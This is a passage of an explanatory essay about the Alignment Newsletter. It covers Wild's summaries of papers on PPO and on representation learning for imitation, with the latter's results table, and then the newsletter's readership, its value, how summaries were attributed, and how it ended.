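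Separating the guess about the task from the behavior saves data, because the agent needs fresh experience from its current policy only to learn how to identify the task. It can learn how to act from older, off-policy data. Wild enjoyed the paper and praised how it built a method with "impressive empirical results" from a few core ideas, but the entry contains no figures to support this.

### Whether learned features help imitation

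Another of Wild's entries in issue 63 covers a paper on policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. One popular member, PPO, is meant to keep each new policy close to the last. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that it did this only with the help of adjustments in the standard code, such as a gradually falling learning rate, that are not part of the algorithm's definition. Wild found the paper too critical in places but thought it would make researchers "usefully uncomfortable", because good results don't prove that a method works for the reasons its theory gives.

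Wild later helped apply a similar check to representation learning. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) asked whether representation learning reduces the number of demonstrations an imitator needs. Wild was one of three equal lead authors, and Shah and Russell were co-authors.

Most of the experiments used behavioral cloning. The researchers chose ten tasks from simulated robot control, video games with automatically generated levels (Procgen), and MAGICAL, which tests whether an imitator copes with changes in appearance and physics. They tried five ways of learning features. Two were contrastive, and the others trained the network to reconstruct the current image, predict the next one, or infer which action led from one image to the next. The imitator learned the features either before or during cloning.

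The important control was image augmentation, randomly altering the training images, for instance by shifting or rotating them. Many representation learning methods include augmentation, so if they are compared only with plain cloning, gains from augmentation could be mistaken for gains from the method. The table compares plain cloning, cloning with augmentation, and cloning with features learned beforehand by SimCLR, a contrastive method. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

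| Task | Cloning alone | With augmentation | With SimCLR pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-easy (robot control) | 452 | 874 | 907 |
| Cheetah-run (robot control) | 617 | 690 | 687 |
| Finger-spin (robot control) | 940 | 730 | 726 |
| Fruitbot, unseen levels (Procgen) | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| MatchRegions (MAGICAL) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MoveToRegion (MAGICAL) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Augmentation usually affected results much more than learned features did, though it sometimes made them worse. In finger-spin, the angle of the finger determines the right action, so rotating the image can mislead the imitator. Across all five methods, 9 of 70 pretraining results were significantly better than cloning with augmentation. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about three or four such results. Five of the nine were on MoveToRegion,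 where turning augmentation off worked about as well.

Learning features during cloning gave mixed results. All five methods raised the cheetah-run score from 690 to between 716 and 724, but one of the contrastive methods cut the score on MoveToCorner, another MAGICAL task, from 0.80 to 0.02. If the team had tested only robot control, they might have concluded that representation learning generally helps.

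Chen and colleagues suggested that the methods learn whatever is most visible, while the right action often depends on small details. A plane and a deer look different in almost every way, but a turn of a few degrees can change the correct move from left to right. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the SimCLR network focused more on the background than on obstacles, because the background changes quickly and so helps to tell frames apart. This complements Shah's point about decoys. Contrastive learning discards what all the candidates share, but what distinguishes them may still be irrelevant to the task.

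The explanation also extends Wild's argument from issue 68. If a representation is good or bad only relative to a standard, then human perception is one standard and choosing the right action is another. Features that suit the first may not suit the second. The team suspected that existing methods would be more useful for predicting rewards, which often depend on large, visible features. Their evidence was mixed. Representations of CoinRun frames clustered by expected reward and not by action, as the team's suspicion would suggest, but pretraining also did little for GAIL, an imitation method that trains a second network, somewhat like a reward function, to tell the imitator from the demonstrator.

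None of this contradicts Wild's enthusiasm for learning from play. Chen and colleagues tested features drawn from a few frames at a time and did not test networks that compress longer sequences. Lynch's robot, by contrast, used vectors that described a whole course of action.

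## Whom the newsletter reached and what its summaries were worth

Wild's entries went out by email and on Twitter, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Xiaohu Zhu offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin, and Shah copied the translations to its main page, hoping more Chinese AI researchers would read it. The entries also stayed in the public spreadsheet, where anyone could find them years later by searching for a paper's title.

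Robert Miles's podcast also carried many issues, though perhaps not Wild's earliest ones. The feed, listed under the names of Shah and others, has 100 episodes, while the newsletter had 173 issues. At the feed's average of one episode every ten days, counting back from July 2022, they would start only around October 2019.

### How many people read it

Email is the only route with useful figures. The counts of people in this table are worked out from the percentages.

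| Date | Subscribers | Opened a typical issue | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 889 | just over 50% (about 450 people) | 10–15% (about 90–130) |
| April 2021 | 2,443 | 39% (about 950) | 4% (about 100) |
| May 2022 | over 2,600 | not given | not given |

Publicity brought in many of the early subscribers. The list grew by 112 in one week of July 2018, which Shah attributed to a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters. Shah did not promote the newsletter after first announcing it, and the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* describes all the growth between 2019 and 2021 as organic. Growth then slowed. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the newsletter already listed 2,600 subscribers in December 2021.

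Neither retrospective has a subscriber count for the months when Wild was writing. If the list grew steadily between April 2019 and April 2021, it had roughly 1,100 to 1,200 subscribers in September 2019 and 1,500 to 1,700 in April 2020. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, the open rate alternated between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah had no idea why. A counting error seems at least as likely as real swings in readership.

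Clicks matter more for judging the summaries. In 2019, between a fifth and a third of the people who opened an issue clicked a link. By 2021 about a tenth did, but the number opening had doubled, so the number clicking had barely changed. Shah thought the rate fell partly because the summaries explained more and partly because each issue covered fewer items. Some readers had no doubt lost interest, and others may have found the papers another way. Still, most readers probably knew most of the papers only through their entries. The results Wild sometimes left out, such as the scores for SQIL and D-REX, were therefore a real loss to them.

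An entry's place in the issue also affected how likely it was to be read. In 2021 Shah advised busy people to read just the highlights. Wild's entry on learning from play was among them, but the two on adversarial examples were not.

### Who the subscribers were

The list was much larger than the field it served. Shah reckoned in April 2019 that even if most researchers in technical AI safety and in AI strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. To find out about the others, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up:

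| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Members of the existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shah had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more. He found it very hard to tell why the people he didn't already know had subscribed.

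The sample is good evidence that the newsletter had an audience outside its own field, but it doesn't establish the size of that audience. Six out of 25 is 24%, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 43%, or about 100 to 390 people. Someone with no public interest in existential risk may still be privately interested in it. Shah also sampled from all subscribers, only about half of whom opened a given issue, so the outsiders may have been the ones who didn't read it.

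Shah was surprised that people outside the field found the newsletter useful, because he wrote for safety researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained. Wild's entries may have suited outsiders better, since a machine learning researcher could follow a summary about imitation learning or adversarial training without a background in alignment. However, nobody recorded which entries these readers liked.

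### A reading group at Oregon State

There is a record of one group of readers. In *AI alignment reading group*, a message to an AI mailing list at Oregon State University, Alex Turner announced that the group would discuss "a fun paper about adversarial examples", the one by Ilyas and colleagues that treats adversarial examples as features. Turner linked to a blog post about the paper, the paper itself, and issue 62 of the newsletter, for "Summaries of paper and counterpoints".

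The message has no visible date, but it was probably sent between February and November 2021, at least a year and a half after issue 62 came out in August 2019. The list's archive begins in February 2021 (Oregon State University, 2021). Turner's group met on Fridays at 1, and in November 2021 an organizer asked Oregon State University's AI list for a new weekly time that would suit everyone.

Turner also referred the group to issue 146 for a summary of a post about how economies and other systems of many agents could endanger humanity. Another message, *Alignment reading group*, linked to a newsletter summary of an article on cooperative AI.

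At least one organizer found the entries useful for teaching long after they were published. Issue 62 was a particularly good choice because it had the paper and the replies together. The messages don't show how many students followed the links. Shah wrote the summaries of the adversarial examples debate. Wild's entry on the follow-up paper appeared six issues later, and Turner did not link to it.

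### Whether it was worth the hours

Shah originally argued that the newsletter was useful for showing researchers what to read. By 2019 he thought most of its value probably came from widening the range of fields each researcher followed. The summaries also saved time, and the opinions gave an outsider's view. One researcher who replied to the first retrospective did not know how else to find all the relevant new papers and posts.

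But the newsletter took Shah 700 to 800 hours in its first year, 300 to 400 of which he would not otherwise have spent. Those extra hours alone were comparable to the total time he had spent on two of his research projects, including the writing and the talks. At first the newsletter took four or five hours a week beyond the reading he wanted to do anyway, and a year later it took eight to ten.

A rough calculation suggests that an issue didn't have to save each reader much time to be worth producing. In 2019 an issue took 15 to 20 hours of work and about 450 people opened it, so it would save as much time as it took if each of them saved two to three minutes beyond the time they spent reading it. That treats everyone's time as equally valuable. If only safety researchers count, and 50 to 100 of them opened each issue, each would have to save 9 to 24 minutes. This is still plausible for anyone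 who would otherwise have read even one of the papers, but much less so for someone who would have read none.

Shah could not confirm any of this because readers hardly ever responded. Apart from one person at CHAI, readers commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. Comments on LessWrong were sparse too. Shah's index of issues there shows none for 34 of the first 52 issues and none for about two in five of the next 121.

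The lack of comments could mean that readers used the newsletter only as a list of links. Shah guessed that he was telling people things they hadn't known but agreed with on reading, and worried that, if so, they might not be learning much. The researcher who relied on the newsletter to find papers had simpler explanations. Email subscribers would never see a comment on a forum, and because the newsletter avoided strong criticism, it seldom contained anything that urgently needed correcting. A fair summary of a paper gave readers little to argue with, whereas Issue 80, on the contested claim that AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, drew 95 comments, far more than any other issue.

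Comment counts are almost useless for judging Wild's entries, because each issue had many entries by several people. Issues 58, 60 and 63 drew 10, 6 and 12 comments, and issues 65 and 68 drew none.

Shah thought the newsletter justified the time he spent on it because people in the field thanked him often enough to suggest that it was useful to them. He thought it was probably very valuable, with a real chance that he was wrong. Two years later he was just as unsure, but the new writers had reduced the time he spent on each issue.

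### One source for a whole field

The other doubt about the newsletter was that it might start information cascades, a risk that had also counted against publishing strong criticism. Shah was not too worried. He expected readers to forget most of the many ideas in each issue, so only a big idea repeated in many issues could spread this way. The most obvious candidate was his own opposition to the account of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that account was still common among researchers after a year of newsletters. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues had, though they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

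This is a reasonable answer about opinions, which readers can disagree with, but it leaves out the choice of papers. Readers can't easily notice a paper that the newsletter never mentioned. By 2021 the choice of papers had become the larger concern. Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that he now selected articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would likely choose quite a different set. He warned that the newsletter no longer gave as good an overview of the field.

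Having more writers probably helped with both problems for a while. CHAI counted eight summarizers in September 2019, and they chose their own articles, so the selection no longer depended on one person's interests. Readers also got judgements they would not otherwise have had, such as Wild's skepticism about behavioral cloning.

This effect was limited because Shah still edited every issue and chose the highlights, and he and Wild worked at the same research center. Shah's added opinion on the paper about robust representations began by agreeing with Wild, but agreement between colleagues is a weak check. The effect was also temporary, because most contributors had stopped writing by April 2021. Nobody measured whether readers' beliefs became more varied in the meantime.

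### Whose summary it was

A second writer's opinions are only useful as a check if readers can tell who wrote them. The email and the podcast's episode notes included bylines, but LessWrong lists every issue under Shah's name, and the spreadsheet has a column headed "My opinion", in which "my" means whoever is named in the summarizer column. Someone who found Wild's entry on robust representations by searching could easily mistake the opinion for Shah's.

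An app called AI Safety Papers made the problem worse. Ozzie Gooen wrote most of it for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute so that people could search a database of safety papers that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel had announced in December 2020. The app showed the newsletter's summaries beside the papers, and one of its tables labeled them "Shah blurb". Shah asked for "Alignment Newsletter blurb" instead, because other people had written some of the summaries. He also asked for a link to the issue each summary came from, so that people could read the opinions and understand phrases like "the previous summary".

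The reply was that the label was meant mainly for the code and would be easy to change, and that the links were a good idea but would require additions to the database. Without the links, app users could read Wild's summary of a paper and not learn that Wild had also written an opinion of it.

The missing context mattered because people used the summaries to judge researchers. One of the app's makers described searching for a person or institution to see how promising they looked, and paying a lot of attention to the blurbs. Shah had advised against this in 2021. He chose articles for what other researchers would gain from hearing about them, which isn't a measure of the work's quality.

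### The last issue

Issue 171 appeared in January 2022, and issue 172 more than five months later, on 5 July. In it, Shah explained that he had been very busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to continue, though not every week. The last issue, 173, appeared on 21 July with summaries of DeepMind's recent language models.

The old issues still have some audience. On 1 May 2026, nearly four years after its final episode, the podcast ranked 51st in Apple's British chart for technology news, although a chart position doesn't show how many people are listening.

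Readers need another source for new research, and there is now far more of it to follow. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, by one count in which a language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract. In 2019 a reader told Shah that an open, exhaustive database of safety research would be valuable, but was unsure whether Shah was the best person to maintain it. Shah agreed that it would be valuable but thought a full-time researcher would do more good by doing research than by summarizing everything.

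AI models have since made that choice less stark. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database that a newcomer to the field built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Its entries are short enough that another model, given a specific research problem, can read them all and pick out the papers worth reading. This serves the same purpose as Shah's early "advertisements", and it can work even for questions that nobody had thought of when a paper came out.
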